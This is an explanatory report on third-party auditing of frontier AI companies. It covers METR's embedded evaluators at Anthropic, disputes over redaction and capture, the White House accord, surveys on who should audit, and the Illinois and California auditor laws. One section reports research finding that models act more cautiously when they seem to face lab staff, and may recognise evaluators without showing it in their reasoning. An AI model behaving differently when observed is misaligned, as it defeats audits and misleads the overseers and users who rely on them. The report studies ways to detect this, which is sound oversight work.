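Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR's access had begun. The two organizations had worked together on several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions.

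Anthropic says evaluators should have expertise in frontier models, hold no shares in the company they evaluate, and not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve for a team that works at Anthropic's desks on Anthropic's computers, because the team needs the company's cooperation every day, even if someone else pays its salaries. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and with Accenture, a consulting company, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face. Consultancies sell many services to many clients, so their financial independence takes more checking than a nonprofit's.

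METR published two reports on 5 November, three weeks after the announcement. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) checks what the company had told the public on the same subject in August. The evaluators saw a private version of the risk report and extensive other unpublished data from Anthropic.

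METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. The two judgements are compatible, because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger is great. The second is still awkward for Anthropic, because a developer that misses an early warning has less time to prepare.

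The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of work "holistic review", in which outsiders trace a developer's reasoning from its evidence to its conclusion. Its main weakness is that documents describe how safeguards are supposed to work, which may differ from how they work in practice. METR's access to other internal data should have reduced that problem. The Forum distinguishes such reviews from replication, in which an assessor reruns the developer's tests and may find mistakes that can't be found by reading about the method. The Forum lists results near a threshold among those most worth replicating, so any tests behind the disputed early warning would be good candidates.

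Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's reports. In return, METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on them. In the assessment of research and development, METR freely shared its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

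Such a rule can distort a report even when the company applies it in good faith. Suppose an evaluator has ten alarming pieces of evidence and ten reassuring ones, and that eight of the alarming pieces but only two of the reassuring ones contain trade secrets. Leaving out those ten pieces leaves two alarming ones and eight reassuring ones. This is a particular danger in reports on how fast AI is improving AI, because a technique that greatly speeds up research is worrying for the same reason that competitors want to know about it.

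Readers who know that evidence is missing can be cautious, but they can't check the evaluator's reasoning. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. A second evaluator might therefore have interpreted it differently. Anthropic could let such an evaluator read the unredacted report and publish only whether they agreed with it, which would reveal no trade secrets.

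OpenAI, like Anthropic, has given METR deep access. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

### Objections to embedding

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that Amodei's idea of the job was "extremely naive". Auditors need documents, but Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents and nobody to question gets no more done than one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. For example, a log might show that someone switched off a safety monitor for three days in June, and an engineer could explain whether that was a routine repair or an attempt to finish a training run on time.

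Chiodo also worries that auditors who have a badge and a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it harder to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University who runs a consultancy, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Some friendships between METR's staff and AI company employees predate its auditing work. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would usually be considered to have a conflict of interest. SE Gyges suspects that, by that standard, METR would have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic.

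These ties are a reason for doubt, though they don't show that METR has softened a finding. METR's view of the early warning threshold is only weak evidence that it will contradict its host in public. METR agreed with Anthropic on the larger question of catastrophic risk, and nobody has yet seen what an embedded team does with a finding that could delay a major release.

Chiodo's two demands conflict, because the conversations that inform an auditor also lead to friendships with the company's staff. One way to ease the conflict would be for some evaluators to gather evidence inside the company while colleagues who had never met its staff interpreted the evidence and wrote the conclusion. The company could also agree to a regular rotation of the evaluators on site, though both measures would require more evaluators.

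A team of six can probably examine only a small part of a large company closely. Chiodo thinks an audit team should mirror the development team role for role, because a team can't audit a role it doesn't understand. If the six worked 40 hours a week on nothing else for the three weeks between the announcement and the reports, they had 720 hours in total. The UK AI Security Institute's blue team spent 240 hours on five models in its sandbagging game and misjudged three of them. The comparison is rough, because METR was answering a different question and its access continues.

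The quality of an evaluation depends on more than access. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, also stressed evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat. Hugging Face may become one of Anthropic's evaluators, so she has an interest in how people define a good evaluator.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. SE Gyges rejects the comparison because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Although Fortune's headline was *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026), a company that grants access voluntarily can also end it, and evaluators know that.

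In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) broadens this objection by asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and, in his view, was winning the commercial race that Amodei wanted to slow. His objection is stronger against the September commitment than against the November outline, because a law could give evaluators a right of entry that no company could withdraw, even if a company's chief executive had suggested the law.

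The sharpest disagreement is about redaction. Chiodo said that anyone who reserves the right to hold things back in a first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei's answer is that, under his original proposal, Anthropic may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Edwards remained wary and expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question". METR's two reports have since given both sides some support. An unwelcome finding about the early warning threshold was made public, as Amodei had promised, but most of the best evidence about research and development was not, so the limit protects conclusions better than the evidence needed to check them.

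### Whom the model thinks it is talking to

An auditor's presence can affect the model as well as the staff. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported giving frontier models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but when the user seemed to work for an AI lab, the models' answers tended to be more cautious, and their reasoning was longer and more critical.

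This could make an audit misleading, because auditors want to know how a model treats ordinary users. Suppose the online shop's assistant recommends the herbal capsule as a substitute for diabetes tablets in 5% of conversations with customers, but in only 4% of those with people it takes for auditors. An auditor who sends 500 probes would expect to find 20 failures where customers would have met 25. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the auditor would need about 6,700 probes under each identity:

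n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 6,700

A small average change can also hide a large effect on a few tasks. If a model's failure rate fell from 50% to zero on two tasks out of 100 and stayed the same on the other 98, the average change would be one percentage point. An auditor who used that average to judge the effect on those two tasks would get the wrong answer.

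The error could make the model look either safer or more dangerous than it is for other users. Extra caution would make it look safer in a test for harmful advice, but longer reasoning might make it look more capable in a test of whether it could do dangerous research.

Embedding evaluators may make the problem worse. An evaluator who uses Anthropic's equipment and internal tools may look to the model like an Anthropic employee, and the models were more cautious with lab employees. Evaluators could reduce the risk by sending each probe at least twice, once with the signs of an internal test and once made to look like an ordinary customer's request. Abeliuk and colleagues' method, which changes only the clues about who is asking, would suit this well.

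Evaluators could sometimes tell from an older model's reasoning that it had recognised the person it was talking to. Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley computer scientist who leads Transluce, told Krywko that in newer models this is "no longer visible". Newer models may no longer recognise people, or they may do so without writing it down. The second explanation is more worrying because the differences in behaviour have continued. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text might help to distinguish the two, but they sometimes invent details.

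Chiodo's solution is to sample what a model does when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Embedded evaluators could do this better than outsiders if the company let them read real conversations, subject to users' privacy. Steinhardt objects that random samples don't help people anticipate new problems. An auditor would probably want both samples of real use, to see how a model behaves now, and deliberate attacks, to see what it might do in situations that have not yet come up.

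### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, two and a half weeks after Amodei's essay, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, are not among them. Under the two-page accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of control:

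- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including whether they hack into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball found that nobody had announced a way to enforce it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The president also doubted that outsiders could do much, telling reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), he was considering a ten-person board to police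 the safety of AI tools. The signatories accepted that the measures might one day become law and agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the clause on outside auditors. The clause allows "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as if the two did the same work, although an evaluation need not judge whether a company meets a standard. It also covers only whether controls are "operating as intended", but an auditor would have to be free to criticise the intention too. If the online shop built a filter to block any reply containing the words "instead of your medicine", the filter could operate as intended and still let the capsule answer through.

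Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An evaluator might agree to examine only a narrow part of a system, or might have helped design the controls being assessed. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited firms, but the wording of the clause confirms the gaps she describes.

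### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of Elon Musk's xAI, and the White House announced a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the commitments:

| What each company agreed to do | By when |
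|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. The board committees could therefore hold their first meetings before any auditor has reported. A company could meet every deadline in the table even if no outsider had tested any of its controls.

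Another difficulty is that companies are to hire their auditors a month before they need standards for the controls being audited. The auditors could use that month to challenge weak drafts, which would benefit the public, but an auditor who helps write a standard may later be reluctant to find fault with it. The standards are also internal, so each company will largely decide what it has to meet, and favourable reports on six companies might reflect different levels of safety.

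The auditors' job also changed between September and December. Under the accord, an outsider assesses whether the company's monitoring works. Under the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), companies "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". This may be loose drafting, but if the auditor does the monitoring, someone else will have to check whether it works, since auditors can't independently assess their own work.

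Finding six suitable auditors in the 28 days between the meeting and the deadline will be hard. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, acknowledges that few organisations can rigorously assess frontier models and that the lack of technical standards makes their results difficult to compare. If each of the six companies wanted a team the size of METR's, they would need 36 people in total, from a field that Brundage and colleagues estimate at a few hundred. Large accountancy and consulting firms could supply enough people more easily than they could supply the technical expertise.

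Sharing auditors would ease the shortage and let the same people compare companies. But Anthropic has already redacted evidence from METR's work to keep it from other developers, and a company with such secrets may not want its auditor to work for a rival soon afterward. If each developer insisted on its own auditor, each auditor would depend on a single client.

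## Surveys and interviews on who should audit

The White House timetable lets each developer pick its own auditor. Researchers and pollsters have asked other people, including auditors, staff at companies that might face an audit, and the public, whom they would choose. Their answers measure trust, not competence. Someone who wants "independent experts" to test the online shop's assistant can't know whether those experts would catch the capsule answer. Trust still matters, because an audit can't reassure people who don't believe it.

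### The 2022 survey of the auditing field

For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini listed 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved or related to audits of algorithms. They interviewed ten leading figures, then sent a questionnaire to contacts at every organisation and received 152 replies. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit. Respondents could give more than one role: 96 called themselves researchers, 65 advocates and three regulators.

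| Subject | Answers from all respondents |
|---|---|
| Compulsory audits | 53% wanted them for high-stakes systems only, 42% for all AI systems |
| Compulsory disclosure | 42% wanted the full code, method and results, 39% only the key figures |
| What the law should specify | 47% wanted it to define an audit, 53% only to give standards and guidelines |
| Who should regulate audits | 73% preferred several agencies, each covering its own field |
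| Existing regulation | 75% called it absent or barely present, 1% sufficient |

Costanza-Chock and colleagues sometimes attribute the support for compulsory audits (95%) and disclosure (82%) to auditors. In their charts, these figures are for all 152 respondents, most of whom had never done an audit. Auditors also stand to gain clients if audits become compulsory.

Few auditors practised the openness that respondents favoured. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven linked to some documentation and four to results. Several cited confidentiality agreements. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the audit firm ORCAA, said that clients "simply won't hire me" if she insists on disclosure.

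The survey's closest measure of trust in particular auditors was a question asking respondents to name the "best in class". Everyone named by more than one respondent had published at least one audit, which Costanza-Chock and colleagues take as a sign that publishing does not reduce trust. That is reasonable, but respondents could hardly have named an auditor whose work was secret. Two of the people named most often, Buolamwini and Raji, co-wrote the study and had helped draw up the list of people to survey.

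Respondents ranked accreditation, an outside body's formal recognition that an auditor is competent and impartial, near the bottom of 13 possible regulatory measures, and 75 people put it last. They may still have supported it, since someone who wanted all 13 measures would have had to put one of them last. Accreditation could become a formality, or shut out journalists and community groups who have exposed harmful systems, but many auditors worried that their peers were not rigorous. The researchers recommended formal evaluation of auditors and, potentially, accreditation. Only 7% of auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools, so an accrediting body would have had little to examine candidates on at the time.

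Auditors agreed less about involving the people a system might harm. Nineteen of the 46 who answered (41%) called it critical, and only two provided documents showing that they had done it. Confidentiality may partly explain why so few provided documents. But the head of internal audit at a social media company described workshops with "lots of sticky notes" that had never led to a change in a model.

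The survey also somewhat supports the view that insiders have better access. No internal auditor reported lacking necessary data or technical access, compared with 58% of contracted auditors and 50% of fully independent ones. These groups had only 12, 16 and 11 members, so a few different answers would have changed the percentages considerably.

Nobody keeps a register of AI auditors, so there is no way to tell how well the 56 auditors surveyed represent the field. At least 17 of them did not class themselves as internal, contracted or independent. The questionnaire was in English, 90 of the 152 replies came from the United States, and one auditor each came from Africa, Asia and South America. The survey also predates ChatGPT and the first audits under New York's law. Its results are best read as the views of a mostly American network of researchers, advocates and auditors in the field's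 early years.

### How practitioners judge an auditor

Later interviews suggest that people in the field judge one another largely by reputation. For *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten experts from companies, non-profits and government bodies, including people who design evaluations or write them up. Three said that they and others assessed evaluators informally, from impressions of the evaluators' work and standing. Judging by reputation can reward good work, but it favours people who are already well known and gives newcomers no clear way to prove their competence.

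Evaluation reports give readers little information for judging the evaluators. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports on leading models from 2023 to 2025. Twelve gave some detail about the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background. Only three gave any information on how the organisation chose its evaluators, what conflicts of interest they had or what contract they worked under, and those three mostly described people hired as a human comparison group rather than the evaluators.

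All three came from developers. The seven reports by outside evaluators, such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute, scored zero on this subject. The scores measure what a report disclosed, so they don't show that any of these evaluators had a conflict. One interviewee thought evaluators left such details out because they lacked time or believed the technical details were enough to show quality. Some readers do want the omitted details. For example, a practitioner whom Park and colleagues interviewed about student audits asked who the testers were.

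The proposed remedy is an "audit card", a standard form on which auditors state their expertise, how the client chose them, who paid and what access they had. Readers could use it to compare auditors on more than how well known they are, but someone would still have to verify the statements.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University heard more from the companies' side in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026). They use "assurance" for a review of a system's development and performance that is meant to improve the system as well as judge it. In their framework, a reviewer interviews everyone from senior managers to users, collects documents, grades each stage of the system's development from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and recommends improvements.

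Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance saw a ten-minute presentation of the framework. Five worked or had worked at large financial or car companies, and the sixth at a non-profit. Most thought the framework was sound and agreed that the field lacked shared standards. But a lawyer at a car company could not "fathom" any of their past or present organisations submitting to third-party assurance, because internal teams often know the business and the system better. Three experts thought companies might be more willing if the process suited their industry. Interviews with six people found through professional contacts can't show how common this reluctance is, but it is consistent with the 2022 survey, in which auditors ranked cost and companies' unwillingness to have an audit at all as their two biggest barriers.

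The researchers also tried the framework on two real systems. They interviewed four people at a large private firm about a tool, since withdrawn, for tagging business documents. One said the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for". They also interviewed seven people at a public agency about a tool for allocating housing assistance. A user of the tool said there was no way to get concrete information about its effects on the people it was meant to help.

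These findings are useful, but the trial did not include internal reviewers for comparison, who might have heard the same complaints. The researchers did not examine either system's data or its measured performance. They also did not interview anyone who needed housing, and one agency employee doubted that such people would understand the questions. Involving affected people was therefore still as difficult as it had been for the auditors in 2022.

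Two experts wanted reviewers to form a continuing partnership with the company. That would help the company act on recommendations, but it could also produce the closeness that critics fear at Anthropic. The framework's definition of "third-party" is loose enough to include a colleague from another department, since it covers anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. New York's auditors disagreed about how much other work an auditor could do for a client and still be independent. The accountancy firm PwC, which helped fund the Carnegie Mellon research, would probably gain from a larger market for assurance.

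Researchers who design audits often do not say who should perform them. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing AI systems whose parts interact, found that most of the audits had no external, independent auditor. More than half of the documents did not specify an auditor's role. Over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, so these figures reflect researchers' plans more than companies' practices.

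### What Americans say about who should test AI

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy organisation, asked Americans who should test AI systems for safety before release. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* dates the survey to 25 April–5 May 2025.

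The three figures add up to 157%, so respondents must have been able to choose more than one tester. At least 20% chose both independent experts (72%) and the government (48%), since those two shares add up to 120%. Supporting outside experts therefore doesn't mean rejecting testing by the government, or even by companies. More people would let each company run tests (37%) than write its own rules (16%).

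Two polls from June 2026 gave respondents different choices. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) polled 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June.

| Poll | What respondents had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Whether the most powerful systems must be "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment" | 89% support, 12% oppose |
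| Verasight | "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" | US government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough 56% |
| AIPI | Whether to support "government safety testing on AI models" | 59% support, 23% oppose, 18% not sure |
| AIPI | Whether companies or the government should set standards and check compliance | Government 62%, companies 24%, not sure 14% |

The first row's support for independent auditors and the last row's support for government auditors don't show which Americans prefer, because neither question let respondents choose between the two. AIPI's question did not offer independent evaluators as an option, so people who distrusted companies could choose only the government or "not sure."

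The 30-point gap between 89% support for independent review and 59% for government testing also exaggerates any preference for independent reviewers. Verasight asked about independent review without offering a "not sure" option or giving any arguments. AIPI offered that option when it asked about government testing, and first told respondents that critics feared government influence over private companies and slower development. If AIPI's undecided respondents had split like the rest, support would have been 59/(59 + 23), or 72%, leaving a gap of 17 points. The arguments, the different samples and a real preference for independent reviewers could all have contributed to that remaining gap.

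Polls often combine the questions of who should test AI systems and whether testing should be compulsory. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) describes a May poll from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in which 71% of respondents favored a mandatory process, 17% favored voluntary testing by companies and 12% favored release without testing. As The Hill describes these options, someone who wanted companies to hire outside testers voluntarily, as Anthropic has done with METR, had no obvious answer.

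Trust in AI companies is low. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 US adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, in which 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. A large majority wanted models to meet independent safety benchmarks, though a company could run an independently written benchmark itself. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought AI companies proposed regulation mainly to benefit themselves, and 9% thought they did so mainly to protect the public. People may be similarly suspicious of a developer's offer to admit auditors.

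The American public and the 2022 respondents largely agree on compulsory outside checks, but some of the company experts interviewed by the Carnegie Mellon researchers doubted that firms would willingly accept outside reviewers. Verasight found that 89% of Americans also favour making companies publish their safety test results. It did not ask whether companies should publish everything or only the key figures, a question on which the 2022 respondents split almost evenly.

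### Surveys outside the United States

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, commissioned the pollster Deltapoll to survey people in nine countries before the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The share who agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in the UK and Singapore. Support for testing by a government-backed institute ranged from 51% in Japan to 65% in Italy.

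In the UK, the figures were 76% for independent experts and 62% for an institute. The order matches Gallup's, but the 14-point gap is smaller than the 24 points in the American results. Respondents answered two separate questions rather than choosing from a list, so they could agree with both. Japan's low figures on both questions may partly reflect a general reluctance to agree with survey statements, so they are weak evidence that the Japanese trust outside testers less.

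### What respondents know about auditing

None of these polls tested whether people knew what an AI audit involves. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on 3,152 US adults in June 2026, found that 68% called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier. Someone can use a chatbot every day and still not know that an auditor may see only the chatbot's answers, or that the developer may choose and pay the auditor.

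Verasight's results show how much it can matter to let respondents say they don't know. When asked whether to trust the government or Anthropic, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation. When asked about such disputes in general, only 35% were unsure, and 49% thought the government should have the final say. Familiarity is not the only difference between the two questions, since trusting someone's judgement is different from accepting their authority. At least 45% of respondents both supported independent review and felt unable to judge the particular case. These views are consistent, because people often want an independent reviewer when they can't judge for themselves.

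The phrase "independent experts" may also attract support because it doesn't identify specific evaluators, whose histories and connections people could object to. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some third-party evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken an interest in AI risk. Government testers also face doubts. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that staff at CAISSI, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office. People who told pollsters in June that they trusted the government may not have been considering this kind of arrangement.

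Pollsters could measure these effects by describing the same auditor differently to randomly chosen halves of a sample. Verasight used this method to test support for a proposal to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. Support was about 64% when the question named Senator Bernie Sanders as the proposal's sponsor and 69% when it mentioned only "a Senator". Pollsters could similarly tell one half that the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the other half that a regulator assigns one. Comparing the answers would show whether public support for independent auditors extends to the kind that developers now hire.

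## Laws and professional standards on who may audit

A legislature that requires an audit has to say who may carry it out. New York City's hiring law rules out auditors with certain ties to the employer but sets no competence requirement. In 2026, Illinois and California passed laws with rules for auditors, and professional bodies and evaluators have created their own credentials and standards. The main duties in the two state laws start in 2028 and 2029, so for now they can be judged only by their wording.

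### Illinois requires a yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the law, which passed despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers.

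The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Each company must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the act's rules on that framework and on related matters, such as the report that must accompany each new model.

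The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of the ways the act lists, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The definition would not cover an assistant that persuaded 500 diabetics, one at a time, to swap their tablets for a herbal capsule.

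The developer also sets its own risk thresholds. The act lists the subjects a framework must cover but does not limit how much risk is acceptable, so an auditor could truthfully report that a developer had followed a weak framework. This is what Mökander and colleagues call a compliance audit, with much of the benchmark written by the developer being audited.

The competence test requires only that an auditor have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit" and have previously hired or contracted technical experts on frontier model safety. The test covers the firm and its hiring record, so a firm that has only used specialists as contractors can meet it. No agency approves auditors beforehand, so the developer first judges whether its own auditor is competent, and the state's Attorney General could dispute the choice only afterwards.

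Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accountancy, that phrase refers to an established body of rules for financial audits. Frontier AI has no comparable rules, so Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". This slightly overstates the problem, since METR and a few other organisations already do much of the technical work. Still, two competent auditors could use quite different methods and both claim to meet the standard.

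### The limits of the Illinois rules on independence and access

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. This rule would exclude an audit firm that owned shares in the developer, or one in which the developer had invested. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result.

The act leaves in place the ordinary pressures on an auditor paid by the company it audits. The developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the following year. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consulting contract worth ten times the audit fee would count. It has no cooling-off period for people who move between the developer and the auditor. If a member of the audit team owned shares in the developer, the report would have to disclose the conflict, but the act does not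 plainly disqualify that person or the audit firm.

The act entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and impose confidentiality. The act does not mention interviews. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who wants auditors to have access to people above all, would probably find this inadequate.

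Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But the developer chooses the redactions, and the act gives the auditor no right to tell readers whether a conclusion depended on the redacted passages, which METR could do at Anthropic.

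The copies that the developer sends to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency are also redacted, and the permitted redactions still apply if either office asks for access. A separate clause exempts "any unredacted version" in their possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters apparently expected the offices to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through an investigation.

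A developer that fails to get the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty. For the smallest company the act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. If a thorough audit cost $2 million, a developer could save money by skipping the first one, although it would then have to publicly explain why.

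A developer that breaks its own framework faces the same penalties, which gives an adverse audit report some force. The penalties also give the developer a reason to prefer an auditor who regards a deviation as too small to mention, since the report has to describe only "material" ones. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who writes a false or careless report, so any deterrent must come from reputation, professional discipline or other laws.

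The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Companies could eventually comply with the act by following a federal law or guidance document that the state agency has designated, but only if that law or document requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. A voluntary scheme such as the White House accord would probably not meet that condition.

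### California registers auditors but does not require audits

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that regulate auditors but do not require any developer to hire one.

*SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) is a law that creates the status of "independent verification organization". By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for granting this status to auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider at least whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and does not depend on the assessed company for its operations or management. Applicants must also set out the measures and methods they plan to use. Auditors may charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates", provided that payment doesn't depend on the result.

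Verification organisations will have to report annually on their methods and on any changes in funding that affect their independence. These reports would supply some of the information Staufer and colleagues found missing from evaluation reports. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending an organisation for reasons including misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses.

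The registry in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) is less voluntary. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A journalist who tested the shop's assistant from outside would probably not need to register, which eases the worry that accreditation could shut out the people who have exposed harmful systems.

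Registration involves no examination. Auditors supply their certifications, the laws they audit under, a description of up to 500 words and an account of their procedures, from which they may redact trade secrets. They must give the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. The agency will publish this information alongside a statement that registration is not an endorsement. But auditors must print their registration number on all advertising for covered audits, and some customers will probably take the number for a seal of approval.

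The final conflict rules go further than those in Illinois:

- An auditor may not take on a company if a financial, business, employment or other tie could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee does not count as such a tie.
- An auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a safeguard it helped to design.
- An audit firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the auditee with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
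- Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the auditee while taking part in the audit.

The last rule used to be much stricter. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analyses a version that barred an auditor from accepting a job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit, to prevent collusion. Under the final law, an auditor can start negotiating for a job within days of signing the report. Someone who hopes to do that has a reason to be agreeable throughout the audit, even if nobody mentions a job until it is over. The ban on recent employees also became narrower and now covers only people who worked on the matter under audit. That change is easier to defend because the field has so few specialists.

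An earlier version, described in the California Legislature's *AB 1405*, also barred auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report. The final text has no separate rule against this, but such a report would surely breach the duty to reach and report conclusions impartially.

Unlike other auditors, licensed accountants count as meeting the registry's independence and competence rules if they comply with California's accountancy law and with the code and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the rules, the state's Board of Accountancy investigates. Accountants have far more experience than AI evaluators of being disciplined by a professional body. But this arrangement leaves a board of accountancy to judge, by general standards of professional competence, whether a firm's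 team can find a hidden objective in a model. Similar doubts about competence arose over the accountancy firms that audit platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act.

California's agency can remove auditors from the registry for misconduct, after notice and a chance to correct the problem, and refer them to the Attorney General. In the earlier example, where honesty costs an auditor $1 million on average and 5% of false reports come to light, the penalty has to exceed $20 million to deter false reports. An audit firm that earns $5 million a year in profit from covered audits and expects to stay in business for five more years would lose $25 million if it were removed, so removal could deter it even if a fine of that size would only bankrupt it. Removal would be a weaker deterrent for a firm that does AI audits as a sideline.

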